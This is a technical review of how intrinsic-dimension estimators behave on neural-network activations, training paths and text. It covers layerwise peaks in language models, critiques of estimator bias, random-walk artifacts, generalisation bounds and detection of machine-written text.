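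The test shows that the corrected value is stable, but it cannot show that the value is accurate, because nobody knows the model's actual dimension. Stability still allows comparisons between data sets of different sizes, but it has been shown only for adding more sentences of the same kind. The participation ratio of activations for 483 translated sentences may differ from the ratio for computer code or conversation, however many neurons and inputs the correction takes into account.

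Chun and colleagues also adapted the method to measure intrinsic dimension. They calculated the corrected ratio using only the points within a certain radius of each point, averaged the results, and shrank the radius until it enclosed as few as four points. They multiplied values from one recording of each response by values from a second recording, so that independent noise cancels on average. On simulated data with moderate noise, this recovered the true dimension as the radius shrank, while TwoNN's estimate was much too high. In recordings from macaque visual cortex, the new estimate was also far below TwoNN's, which suggests that much of the dimension TwoNN found there came from noise.

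## The rise and fall of estimated dimension across layers

Researchers often use nearest-neighbour estimators to compare the layers of a network. They pass thousands of inputs through it, treat each layer's activations as a separate cloud of points, and estimate the dimension of each cloud. In many networks the estimate rises over the early layers, peaks and then falls. The estimators' biases still apply here, but the random-walk artifacts don't, because the points come from separate inputs and have no time order.

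### Images, proteins and text

Ansuini and colleagues discovered the pattern in convolutional networks that classify photographs, and reported it in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (2019). According to Schulte and Rügamer, the study applied TwoNN to 500 images from each of seven categories and averaged the seven estimates. Networks with lower estimates in the last hidden layer tended to classify new images more accurately.

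Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in transformers trained on proteins and on images (*The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, 2023). They averaged the activations over all positions in each input and applied TwoNN to about 25,000 proteins and 90,000 images. In the protein models, the estimate peaked at 20 to 32 in the first third of the network, with higher peaks in larger models, then settled between 5 and 7 before rising again near the output. In the two larger image models, it peaked at 28 and 32, fell to 22 and then rose to a second, lower peak.

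The main study of language models is *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, by Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024). They studied five models, each with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates per activation: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and OPT-6.7B. From each of three collections of text, they took 50,000 sequences of 20 words and divided them into five batches of 10,000. They recorded the activation at the last token, because only that token can carry information about the whole sequence, and estimated dimension with Gride, usually comparing the distances to the 32nd and 64th nearest neighbours.

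All five models had a peak in estimated dimension, with values in the tens. It began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, except in OPT, where it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. Every model also had a second peak near the output, which was smaller than the first except in OLMo, where the two were equally high.

Two controls suggest that the main peak depends on what the models have learned about language. When the researchers shuffled the words of each collection before cutting it into sequences, the estimate stayed low in every layer. Differences in vocabulary can't explain this result, because shuffling preserves word frequencies, so the real and shuffled sequences had much the same mix of final words. The peak was also absent before training and grew as Pythia trained.

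The neighbourhood size varied between comparisons. For the earliest Pythia checkpoint, the researchers used the 4th and 8th neighbours on two of the three collections. For later checkpoints, they mostly used the 32nd and 64th. Larger neighbourhoods tend to lower the estimate, so this change would have hidden some of the growth rather than created it.

Joshi and colleagues used three estimators to test 28 language models on multiple-choice questions. In many of the models, the estimated dimension rose and then fell across layers. This pattern was clearest in the outputs of the MLP blocks, which process each position separately. The estimate changed more gradually in the residual stream.

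### What changes at the peak

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues call the peak an "abstraction phase", in which the model first builds a full analysis of the text. To test this, they trained small classifiers, called probes, on each layer's activations. Probes for superficial properties, such as sentence length, became less accurate as the estimate rose. Probes for syntax and meaning reached roughly their best accuracy within the peak. One of these was trained to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, and another whether a random word had replaced a noun or verb.

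The researchers also trained linear classifiers to recognise positive film reviews and toxic comments. The classifiers reached full accuracy within the peak too, which suggests that activations from those layers are useful for new tasks.

Accuracy on the tasks about meaning stayed high after the peak, while the estimated dimension fell. The estimate therefore can't measure how much a layer represents about meaning. At most, the rise marks where the model finishes extracting that information.

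This also helps to reconcile the result with an apparently opposite finding by Valeriani and colleagues, that meaning was clearest after the peak, where the estimated dimension was low. In the protein models, about 80% of a protein's ten nearest neighbours in those layers were its distant evolutionary relatives, compared with about 40% in the last hidden layer. In an early test on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, neighbours were most likely to have the same sentiment at the first low point after a peak.

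The two groups measured different things. A trained probe can find a property that varies along one direction even if many other directions vary too. Neighbour distances depend on every direction, so a property stands out among neighbours only after the unrelated variation has shrunk. Probes could therefore detect a property while the estimated dimension is rising, and neighbour searches could detect it while the dimension is falling. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues likewise suggest that differences in method, including the use of last tokens instead of averages, may explain part of the disagreement.

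They have other evidence that doesn't depend on estimating a dimension. They took each text's nearest neighbour in one set of activations, ranked it among that text's neighbours in another set and averaged the ranks. The result, called the information imbalance, is

Δ(A → B) = (2/N²) Σ rᵢⱼ,

where j is the nearest neighbour of text i in set A and rᵢⱼ is its rank in set B. A value near 0 means that nearest neighbours in A are also close in B, and a value near 1 means that they are no closer than chance. From the peak layers to the first layer, the imbalance was high, so texts that were neighbours at the peak had not been neighbours at the start. Between the peak layers of different models it was low. The models had therefore arrived at similar arrangements of the texts, whatever the dimension of those arrangements.

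The link to model quality is weaker. Across 15 combinations of model and text collection, next-word prediction was better when the peak began earlier (a rank correlation of 0.65 between onset and prediction error, p = 0.01). Prediction was also better when the peak was higher, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.09). The 15 combinations come from only five models, so they are not independent, and even the first result is less certain than its p-value suggests.

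### The peak and the brain

The middle layers of language models also predict human brain activity best. In *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024), Cheng and Antonello found that a layer's estimated dimension closely tracked how well it predicted brain scans. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello extended the comparison in 2026 to six language models and three speech models. They used fMRI scans of three people who each listened to about 20 hours of podcasts, and recordings from electrodes on the brains of nine people who heard one 30-minute podcast.

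A linear model fitted for each layer predicted brain activity, measured by fMRI, from that layer's activations. In five of the six language models, the rank correlation across layers between estimated dimension and how well the linear model predicted brain activity was between 0.82 and 0.94. In the sixth, the smallest Pythia model, it was 0.33, which was not significant. The layer that best predicted brain activity was usually within one layer of the dimension peak and always within five.

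Correlations between two curves across layers are easy to overrate, because neighbouring layers are similar and so both curves are smooth. Two parabolas over 32 layers, one peaking at layer 12 and the other at layer 16, have a correlation of 0.76 even if they are otherwise unrelated. A permutation test that shuffles the layers doesn't account for the smoothness, because shuffling destroys it.

The changes during training are somewhat better evidence. In Pythia-6.9B, estimated dimension and brain prediction both increased, and their peaks settled at almost the same layer (13 for dimension and fMRI, 12 for the electrodes). A shared architecture would not by itself make the two peaks move together. When the researchers trained one layer of a speech model to predict fMRI scans directly, its estimated dimension rose, and they could decode meaning from it more accurately.

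However, high dimension alone isn't enough to predict brain activity well. The researchers built random features by assigning each word a random vector and passing it through sine-like functions. These features had estimated dimensions above 150 but predicted fMRI activity with a correlation of only about 0.04, while the models' best layers had lower dimensions and correlations above 0.1. The researchers conclude that high dimension is a by-product of learning rich features of language, not the reason those features resemble brain activity.

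Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, found a related pattern for vision. They used language models' activations for image captions to predict the brain activity of people who had seen only the images. Prediction was best at intermediate layers, shortly after syntactic and semantic structure is thought to emerge.

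### Why the true dimension should not rise

Schulte and Rügamer argue that these estimates do not track intrinsic dimension. Their argument uses the pointwise dimension, which TwoNN, Gride and the Levina–Bickel estimator are all meant to measure. If μ(r) is the probability that a random data point lies within distance r of a given point, the pointwise dimension at that point is the limit of log μ(r)/log r as r shrinks to zero. For points spread evenly over a sheet, μ(r) is proportional to r², so the limit is two.

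Most components of a neural network are Lipschitz maps, meaning that there is some factor L by which they can stretch distances at most. Suppose that the probability of lying within a small distance ρ of a point is ρ^d. After the map, all of those data points are within r = Lρ of the point's new position. The probability of lying within r is therefore at least

ρ^d = (r/L)^d = r^d/L^d.

As r shrinks, the factor 1/L^d stays the same, so the probability can't shrink faster than r^d. The dimension after the map is therefore at most d. A Lipschitz layer can lower the dimension, for instance by projecting a sheet onto a line, but can't raise it.

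Standard self-attention is an exception because it has no single factor L for all possible inputs, but it has one for inputs of limited size, so the theorem still holds for those. The theorem also holds if the data lie on several separate surfaces, such as one for each type of object. Schulte and Rügamer checked this case by estimating the dimension of each image category separately in the classifier ResNet-34, and the estimates still rose.

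Since the true dimension never rises, they conclude that the estimators' bias can't be consistent and that the rising curves can't be correct even as relative measurements.

The theorem applies less directly to transformers than to image classifiers, because it requires each layer's activation to be a function of the previous layer's activation alone. A convolutional network's whole output meets this requirement, but the activation at a transformer's last token does not, because attention also brings in information from the other tokens. For example, if every text in a sample ends in the same word at the same position, the last-token activations at the input are a single point, with dimension zero. After the first layer they differ, because they now depend on the rest of the text. If the earlier tokens varied continuously, the true dimension at the last position could rise, up to the dimension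 of the whole input. The same is true of averages over positions, which Valeriani and colleagues used.

But text doesn't vary continuously, and Schulte and Rügamer base their second argument on this. A vocabulary is finite, so the possible texts can be put in a numbered list, and each text produces one activation per layer and position. If a text has probability c, then μ(r) around its activation is at least c however small r is. Since log r goes to minus infinity while log c stays fixed, the ratio goes to zero. The dimension of a language model's activations is therefore zero at every layer.

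This argument is correct but has little bearing on the estimates. There are about 10¹⁰² sequences of 20 tokens from Llama 3's vocabulary of roughly 128,000. Most are nonsense, but a sample of 10,000 texts is still far too small to reach the scale at which individual points would matter. The argument also rules out any fall in dimension, and it would apply equally to stored images, which have a finite number of possible pixel values. Schulte and Rügamer exempt images because the light a camera records is continuous, so the gaps between pixel values come only from storage.

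A single curve can pass through any finite set of points, as Binnie and colleagues noted, so the activations alone don't determine which surface to choose. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, avoids this problem by assuming that the activations lie within a smooth surface and treating the estimates as its dimension. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* instead accepts Schulte and Rügamer's distinction between an estimator's behaviour and the true dimension.

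### Distances that grow together

To find out what the estimates do track, Schulte and Rügamer ran 10,000 Wikipedia passages through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B and recorded the last-token activations. They applied Gride at six scales, from the 1st and 2nd neighbours to the 32nd and 64th. In all three models, the estimates rose most clearly over the early layers.

The distances between neighbours also grew from layer to layer. In the early layers, distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, so their ratios shrank towards one. The estimators give high values for dimension when these ratios are close to one. In later layers, the distances to far neighbours grew slightly faster, and the estimates fell a little.

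It matters that the distances grow by similar amounts and not by the same factor. Suppose that the first two neighbours are typically at distances of 10 and 11. Using the median formula for TwoNN, log 2/log μ:

| Change | Distances | Ratio | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 and 11 | 1.10 | 7.3 |
| Both distances double | 20 and 22 | 1.10 | 7.3 |
| Both distances grow by 10 | 20 and 21 | 1.05 | 14.2 |

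The activation vectors also became longer from layer to layer, closely matching the growth in distances. But as the second row shows, scaling up all the activations can't raise the estimate unless they also spread in new directions. If each layer adds a different vector to each text's activations, and these additions are nearly perpendicular to one another, the estimate rises just as it does with measurement noise. The shuffled-text control is valuable because the estimate can't be used on its own to distinguish noise from information about the text.

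Schulte and Rügamer ruled out two other explanations. The number of coordinates is 4,096 at every layer, so it can't cause a change between layers. The average cosine between the activations of different texts also stayed fairly constant, at about 0.2 for Llama and Mistral and 0.8 for Pythia.

They then measured how evenly the variance was spread over directions. If pᵢ is the share of the variance along principal component i, the entropy of the shares is

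S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

S is log 10, or about 2.3, when ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, and it is close to zero when nearly all the variance lies along one direction. Like the participation ratio, this entropy measures linear spread. It rose strongly in the early layers of all three language models and fell later, much like the dimension estimates. The entropy and the dimension estimates also resembled each other in vision transformers and convolutional networks. Schulte and Rügamer therefore suggest that the published curves reflect how variance spreads over directions and then concentrates again.

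The resemblance has the same weakness as the brain correlations, since it is between two smooth curves with one main hump each. The two measures are also probably not interchangeable. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello found in their brain study that linear measures of dimension gave weaker results than Gride, so the distances between neighbours may contain some information that the overall spread does not.

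### Stretching a ribbon

An estimate can rise for a good reason while the true dimension stays the same. Suppose a layer receives 10,000 points scattered evenly along a very long, narrow ribbon and stretches the ribbon sideways. The stretch and its inverse are both Lipschitz maps, so the theorem applies in both directions and the dimension is exactly two before and after.

TwoNN measures dimension at about the distance of the nearest neighbour, not in the limit of zero distance. If the ribbon is much narrower than that distance, the nearest neighbours are the next points along its length, and the ribbon looks like a line. We can calculate the estimate from the expected number of points within each distance. The table gives widths in units of the average spacing between successive points along the ribbon's length.

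| Width of the ribbon | True dimension | TwoNN estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 2 | 2.0 |

Although the layer creates no new dimension, the rise in the estimate from one to two reflects a real change in the distances between points. Before the stretch, differences across the ribbon were too small to affect which points were neighbours, and afterwards they mattered as much as differences along it. A later layer that responds to distances of that size would have two usable directions instead of one.

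*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) gives a similar explanation for rises near the input. If one coordinate of the data is much larger than the others, the data appear one-dimensional, and a network that shrinks this coordinate makes the others detectable. Brightness may be such a coordinate in photographs. Valeriani and colleagues, citing Ansuini and colleagues, note that brightness variations can change the estimate considerably.

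Schulte and Rügamer propose that a reliable estimator should never give a higher dimension after a Lipschitz layer than before it. This is a demanding standard, because no method that relies on neighbour distances can detect the width of the ribbon, which is a hundred times smaller than the spacing between points. Their theorem rules out the claim that middle layers have more intrinsic dimensions than early ones, but not the weaker claim that more directions vary at the scale of the distances between texts. The controls with shuffled text and untrained models support the weaker claim just as well.

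### Nouns, prepositions and the number of distinct words

The estimates also depend on the texts sampled. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) first compared nouns and prepositions in Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers. The researchers took Wikipedia passages ending in a noun or a preposition, recorded the activation at the last token and applied Gride to 10,000 samples of each type. Nouns had a substantially higher estimated dimension at nearly every layer. One possible explanation is that nouns have richer meanings.

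Nouns initially had a higher estimated dimension than prepositions, but the noun sample contained more than 2,600 different words and the preposition sample only about 43. When the researchers used 25 words of each kind, with 400 samples per word, prepositions had the higher estimate.

The reversal happens because activations for the same word tend to form a cluster, even when the word appears in different contexts. If N samples are divided equally among n words, each word has m = N/n samples, and each point has m − 1 others in its own cluster. Osman and colleagues use k for the farther of the two neighbours that Gride compares, so k = 128 means the 64th and the 128th. There are three cases:

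- If k is less than m, both neighbours can belong to the same word. The estimate then describes how one word's activations vary with context.
- If k is at least m but k/2 is less than m, the nearer neighbour can belong to the same word but the farther one can't.
- If k/2 is at least m, both neighbours must belong to other words. The estimate then describes how different words are arranged.

The switch begins when m = k, or when the number of distinct words is

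n = N/k.

For 10,000 samples and k = 128, this is 78 words. The switch is complete at twice that number, or 156. The first comparison had nouns and prepositions on opposite sides:

| Sample | Distinct words | Average samples per word | What k = 128 measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositions, unmatched | 43 | 233 | Mostly variation within a word |
| Nouns, unmatched | 2,600 | 4 | Variation between words |
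| Either kind, matched | 25 | 400 | Variation within a word |

The matched comparison is fairer. It suggests that a typical preposition's activation varies with context in more directions than a typical noun's, but it doesn't show whether prepositions as a class are more varied than nouns.

Osman and colleagues tested the formula with eleven samples containing from one to 10,000 different nouns. For k between 16 and 512, the switch always occurred at the predicted number of words, and the curves for different k coincided when plotted against k/m. The formula has no adjustable parameters, so these results are strong evidence for the explanation. The switch also appeared with Levina and Bickel's estimator, in seven other models, and in samples that mixed several parts of speech.

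The researchers checked directly that activations of the same word cluster together. In early and middle layers of Qwen3-8B, nearly all of a point's m − 1 nearest neighbours were activations of the same word. By the final layers, the share had fallen to 0.2–0.4 in the samples with the most varied vocabulary, still far above chance.

The number of nouns has opposite effects in the two regimes. When k is less than m, samples with fewer nouns have higher estimates. Osman and colleagues conjecture that more samples per noun reveal more of the ways in which context can change it. But the edge bias of these estimators would have the same effect. Suppose each noun's activations fill a 50-dimensional ball. With one noun, the ball contains 10,000 points, and the 64th and 128th neighbours are among the closest. With 50 nouns, each ball contains only 200 points, so the neighbourhood covers much of the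 ball and extends far beyond its edge. The approximation for a ball gives estimates of roughly 29 for one noun, 19 for 25 nouns and 15 for 50 nouns, although the true dimension is 50 each time.

When both neighbours belong to other words, samples with more nouns have higher estimates, but the increase levels off. In a sample with 2,500 nouns, at least 99.4% of neighbours at k = 512 already belong to other words. Doubling the number of nouns raises this only to 99.8% and barely changes the estimate.

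The peak in the middle layers appeared in both regimes, so neither the number of distinct words nor the switch can explain it. It appeared even when all 10,000 passages ended in the same noun, so the activations differed only because of the preceding text.

Samples near the switch had a second, sharp peak in the late layers, which Osman and colleagues identify as an artifact. With 100 nouns and k = 128, for example, the 64th neighbour can lie inside a word's cluster, but the 128th must lie outside it. While the clusters are tight, the gaps between them keep the estimate low. When the clusters loosen in late layers, the estimate rises, even if the dimensions of the clusters and the whole vocabulary have not changed.

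The late peaks that Cheng, Doimo and colleagues found could have the same cause. Their sequences ended in whatever word came twentieth, so sequences ending in the most common words had only neighbours that ended in the same word, while those ending in rare words did not. "The" makes up roughly 5% of English text and would end about 500 of 10,000 sequences, many more than the 64 neighbours they usually examined with Gride. If a word ended only ten sequences, their neighbours would include sequences ending in many other words. Repeating the analysis with each final word used only once would show whether the late peaks remain.

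## Dimension estimates on texts and training paths, where neighbours in time are neighbours in space

Nearest-neighbour estimators assume independent points, but successive checkpoints of a training run or successive tokens of a text are not independent. If a path moves only a little at each step, a point's nearest neighbours are the points just before and after it. The estimate then reflects how the path moves rather than how many directions it has covered.

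### Why a random walk appears two-dimensional

In a high-dimensional random walk with steps of length one, the squared distance between two positions is about the number of steps between them. Away from the ends, each position has two neighbours at a distance of about 1, two at √2, two at √3 and so on. It therefore has about 2r² neighbours within a distance of r. This count grows with the square of the distance, as it does on a flat sheet, so the walk appears two-dimensional however many dimensions it moves in.

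The following values come from applying the estimators' formulas to these distances, not from a published study. The farthest of 20 neighbours is at distance √10, and the logarithms in Levina and Bickel's formula sum to 10 log 10 − log 10! ≈ 7.92. Dividing this sum by 19 and inverting the result gives a dimension estimate of 2.4. With 100 neighbours, the estimate is 2.1.

TwoNN fails in the opposite direction. A position's first two neighbours are one step away on either side, so their distances differ only through chance variation in step length. If the noise is normally distributed and equally strong in all D dimensions, the average logarithm of their ratio is √(2/(πD)), and TwoNN's estimate for a long walk is

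d̂ ≈ √(πD/2).

This is 40 in 1,000 dimensions and 125 in 10,000.

Many studies of paths and texts use another estimator, the persistent homology dimension. The version they use is computed from the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of lines that connects all the points. When n points are spread evenly in d dimensions, the typical gap between neighbours shrinks as n^(−1/d), so the tree's total length grows as n^(1−1/d). The method draws random subsets of different sizes n, plots the logarithm of the tree's length against the logarithm of n, and converts the slope m into a dimension, 1/(1 − m).

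For a random walk, the tree connects the sampled positions in order of time. If n positions are sampled from N, they are about N/n steps apart, so each line is about √(N/n) long and the whole tree is about √(Nn) long. The slope is ½ and the dimension is again two. In practice the estimate is slightly higher, because samples can't be less than one step apart. Comparing subsets containing a tenth of the positions with the whole walk gives an estimate of 2.2.

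More generally, if the distance a path covers in t steps grows as t^H, its apparent dimension is 1/H:

| Path in many dimensions | Distance after t steps grows as | Apparent dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line at constant speed | t | 1 |
| Random walk | t^0.5 | 2 |
| Noisy path that tends to double back | t^0.25 | 4 |
| Independent samples | does not grow | As high as the sample allows |

In *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Birdal, Lou and colleagues (2021) simulated Lévy processes, which are random walks with occasional very large jumps, in 128 dimensions. The size of the jumps depends on a tail index between 1 and 2, and an index of 2 gives an ordinary random walk. The path's true fractal dimension equals its tail index. With 100 to 1,500 points, the persistent homology estimate followed the tail index closely but was slightly too high,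 as the calculation predicts. TwoNN did worse, and for an ordinary random walk in 128 dimensions, whose true dimension is 2, the formula above gives a TwoNN estimate of about 14.

### Coloured noise and the search for chaos

Physicists encountered this problem in the 1980s while looking for chaos in irregular measurements. A chaotic system can settle onto a strange attractor, a shape that often has a small, fractional dimension. They measured it with the correlation dimension, which is based on counts of close pairs of points. Provenzale (1992) recalls in *Distinguishing between low dimensional dynamics* that some researchers took a small, finite value as proof of a strange attractor.

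In *Finite correlation dimension for stochastic systems with power-law spectra*, Provenzale and Osborne (1989) showed that coloured noise whose power at frequency f falls as 1/f^α has a finite correlation dimension, even though it contains no attractor. In such noise, slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones. Theiler (1991), in *Some comments on the correlation dimension of 1/f noise*, gives the dimension as 2/(α − 1) in the range of distances where the path is fractal. A random walk has α = 2, so its correlation dimension is two.

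Theiler's 1986 remedy is to leave out pairs of points that are close together in time. The minimum separation, now called the Theiler window, should be longer than the time over which the series remains correlated with itself, and the recording must be much longer than the window.

A random walk never meets this condition, because its positions remain correlated over the whole recording. In the limit of many dimensions, the 20-neighbour estimate for a random walk rises from 2.4 to 45 if the estimator ignores positions within 100 steps of each point, and to 425 if it ignores those within 1,000 steps. Theiler concludes that, for such noise, a good method would exclude every pair and report that more data are needed instead of returning a dimension.

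Whether a dimension estimate should exclude neighbours in time depends on what it is meant to describe. The path of a random walk has a fractal dimension of two, and an estimate of the path's dimension should include them. An estimate for the region that a system keeps returning to should exclude them, because two successive points are close whether or not the system ever returns.

### Does a training path's dimension predict generalisation?

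In 2020, Umut Şimşekli and colleagues linked the fractal dimension of a training path to the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's performance on its training data and on new data. Birdal and colleagues, who included Şimşekli, extended the theory to the persistent homology dimension. Under their assumptions, the gap in loss anywhere on the path is, with probability at least 1 − γ, no larger than

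2B√([(dim + 1) log²(nL²) + log(7M/γ)]/n).

Here n is the number of training examples, B is the largest possible loss and L limits how quickly the loss can change with the parameters. M limits how strongly the path can depend on the training data. The upper limit on the gap is smaller for a path with a lower dimension, but the gap itself may not be.

To test the theory, Birdal and colleagues trained several image classifiers with different learning rates and batch sizes. They estimated each path's dimension from the last 1,000 training steps for AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and the last 200 for the others. Networks with lower path dimensions tended to generalise better. For AlexNet on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, the rank correlation between dimension and generalisation gap was 0.93, 0.36 and 0.73 at three batch sizes.

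Their algorithm did not exclude neighbours in time, which is appropriate for a theory about the path itself. But the estimate is better understood as a measure of how directly the network moves late in training, because a path can have a low dimension without being confined to a few directions, as the random walk shows.

In *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*, Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024) tested whether the dimension predicts generalisation or merely reflects the training settings. They trained networks with six learning rates and six batch sizes, then recorded 5,000 further steps after each network had converged. They measured distances between checkpoints both by the difference in parameters and by the average difference in loss on the training examples. The table gives rank correlations with the generalisation gap. MNIST is a set of handwritten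 digits.

| Network and task | Dimension from parameters | Dimension from losses | Length of final parameter vector | Learning rate divided by batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, house prices | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| 7 layers, house prices | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| 5 layers, MNIST | 0.67 | 0.77 | −0.93 | −0.95 |
| 7 layers, MNIST | 0.78 | 0.88 | −0.97 | −0.98 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | −0.31 | −0.98 | −0.98 |

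In the three classification tasks, the ratio of learning rate to batch size, which is known before training starts, predicted the gap better than either dimension did. The length of the final parameter vector also correlated with the gap more strongly than either dimension did in all five cases, although the direction of the correlation differed between tasks.

Tan and colleagues then compared networks with the same batch size and adjusted for learning rate. For the five-layer MNIST network, the correlation between the parameter-based dimension and the gap was 0.63 at the smallest batch size. At the other five it was between −0.08 and 0.22, and never significant. The loss-based dimension did better on MNIST, particularly with seven layers. But for house prices its adjusted correlation was mostly negative, reaching −0.82, whereas the theory suggests a positive correlation.

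The learning rate can affect the estimate only by changing how distances over short intervals compare with those over long ones, for example by making the path double back more often. Merely making every step longer would multiply all distances by the same factor and leave the slope unchanged.

In two further experiments, dimension did not reliably track generalisation. In the first, Tan and colleagues trained networks on random labels before training them on the real ones, which makes them generalise poorly. This raised the dimension for AlexNet, as expected, but lowered it for a five-layer MNIST network and a smaller convolutional network. In the second, they increased a network's width, and test accuracy rose, fell and rose again, a pattern known as double descent. The parameter-based dimension followed this pattern, but the generalisation gap did not.

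The dimension may still be useful as a training signal. Birdal and colleagues added the estimated dimension of the latest training steps to the loss of a small image classifier, so that training would also reduce that dimension. Test accuracy improved, most at learning rates where ordinary training worked badly. Discouraging certain kinds of movement can therefore help, but this isn't evidence that the network's capacity is two or three dimensions.

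### Human and machine text

In *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Robust Detection of AI-Generated Texts*, Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2023) used the persistent homology dimension to distinguish human from machine writing. They passed texts of about 300 tokens through RoBERTa, a language model that reads text in both directions, and treated each text's token activations as a separate cloud of points. The estimated dimension averaged between 9 and 10 for human-written English texts and about 8 for text from GPT-2, OPT and GPT-3.5.

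These numbers are unlikely to be accurate counts of dimensions. By Eckmann and Ruelle's argument, 300 points can support a dimension estimate of at most about 5 over a tenfold range of distances. Levina and Bickel's estimator also gave values of about 12 for the same kinds of human text, so the choice of estimator affects the result more than who wrote the text.

The random-walk artifact can't by itself explain an estimate of 9, because it would give 2. But Tulchinskii and colleagues did not report excluding neighbouring tokens, which share most of their context. If machine text changes more smoothly from one token to the next, this could lower its estimate. Repeated words could have a similar effect, because their activations tend to cluster. In the researchers' tests, texts that repeated a single token had the lowest dimensions and texts of random tokens had the highest.

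The difference helps detect machine-generated text whether or not it is a difference in dimension. Human scores have a standard deviation of about 1.0 to 1.3. If machine scores also have a standard deviation of about 1.3, then with a gap of 1.5, a random human text scores higher than a random machine text about 79% of the time. For ChatGPT text in ten languages, the measured rate averaged 78%.

With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, the dimension-based method caught 40% of GPT-3.5's texts, compared with 30% for OpenAI's detector at the time. After a program paraphrased the texts, the figures were 41% and 16%. A classifier trained on examples was over 99% accurate on the type of text it had seen, but only 39% to 69% accurate on other types. The dimension-based classifier's accuracy stayed between 77% and 86%. When only the model that wrote the text changed, the trained classifier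 did better than the dimension-based one, with at least 93% accuracy compared with 76% to 84%.

The method also wrongly flagged fewer essays by people writing in a second language, but it still flagged 26% of them, compared with 58% for OpenAI's detector and 52% for GPTZero, a commercial detector.

A fixed threshold doesn't work across languages. Human texts in Chinese and Japanese had dimensions of about 7, lower than English machine text. *Counter Turing Test (CT²)* (2024), a study of detecting machine-written Hindi, found values of 6 to 7 for Hindi. The threshold also depends on how a model generates text. When a model chooses its words more randomly, its text can have a higher dimension than human writing, which reverses the order the test relies on.

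Short texts are another weakness. Many of the texts that the method misclassified were very short, and Tulchinskii and colleagues suspect that the dimension estimate is less accurate for them. The generators they tested are now several generations old, so these detection rates may not hold for current models.

### The correlation dimension of a text

*Correlation Dimension of Natural Language in a Statistical Manifold* (2024) studied a language model's predictions instead of its activations. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Du and Tanaka-Ishii treated each list of probabilities as a point and measured how the number of pairs within a given distance grew as that distance increased. They mostly left out positions where the model gave one token a probability of at least one half, because those points formed separate patterns around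 individual words.

For books of 150,000 words, the average correlation dimension was 6.4 in English, 6.8 in Chinese, 7.3 in Japanese and 5.8 in German. Shuffling the words of English books raised it to 13, and randomising the model's weights raised it to 80. Du and Tanaka-Ishii suggest that natural language has a common dimension of about 6.5.

The count included all pairs, even those close together in the text, but this probably doesn't explain the result. On logarithmic axes, the curve for *Don Quixote* was nearly straight, with a slope of 6.4, as the share of pairs counted rose from one in 100 million to one in ten. Pairs within 50 words of each other make up only about 0.07% of all pairs in a text of that length. They could dominate the count at the shortest distances, but would be less than 1% of it at the longest. If they were responsible for the slope, the curve should bend where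 pairs farther apart in the text begin to outnumber them.

Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, used the logarithms of the probabilities and a different range of distances. They fitted the slope between the distance at which ten pairs are close and the distance at which each point has one close neighbour on average. For a text of 20,000 tokens, that range runs from 10 to 10,000 close pairs. Such a text has almost 20,000 pairs of adjacent tokens and about a million pairs within 50 tokens of each other, so nearby tokens could account for the whole fit.

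Predictions often change sharply from one token to the next, which limits this risk. After "the", for example, a model assigns high probability to nouns and adjectives, but its predictions change once the noun appears. But Du and Tanaka-Ishii report that the smallest distances mostly reflect local similarities, such as those between positions one word apart. Excluding pairs within 50 tokens of each other would remove only 0.5% of all pairs and would show how much these nearby pairs affect the estimate.

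The average was again about 6.5 for well-trained models, but one model's estimates ranged from 3.3 to 8.3 across 60 long encyclopedia articles on philosophy. The estimate also depended on how much context the model could use. It rose from about 3 with one token of context to 8 with 32 tokens, then fell to about 6.5 with longer contexts.

Serial correlation is a better explanation for the lowest values. Texts that repeated a short pattern, such as "ab", had an average dimension of 1.8, and Du and Tanaka-Ishii compare the model's changing predictions to a random walk. In the 2024 study, a simulated network that grew by one connection at a time, which they describe as a counterpart of a random walk, had a dimension of 2.00. Any slowly wandering path in many dimensions would give a value near two, so the 1.8 doesn't show that repetitive text has two underlying variables.

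The estimate can still help to identify bad text. Du and Tanaka-Ishii asked GPT-4o for normal, bland and incoherent answers to 20 prompts, and made repetitive ones by repeating a sentence. They then measured the answers with another model, Falcon3-10B. Perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, rose for incoherent text and fell for the other two. The correlation dimension fell for all three:

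| Text | Correlation dimension | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.04 | 10.79 |
| Bland | 4.51 | 4.24 |
| Incoherent | 3.96 | 13.24 |
| Repetitive | 3.80 | 1.25 |

But a low dimension isn't a general sign of incoherence, since randomly shuffled words have a high one.

The dimension also changed during training in ways that perplexity did not reflect. In the larger Pythia models, it fell, rose and then gradually fell again, while perplexity improved throughout. In the two smallest, it rose suddenly to about 8 near the end, just as the models became worse at repeating a sequence from their input. Even if 8 isn't the true number of dimensions, the rise is useful evidence that the models changed, because every checkpoint was measured on the same texts with the same method.

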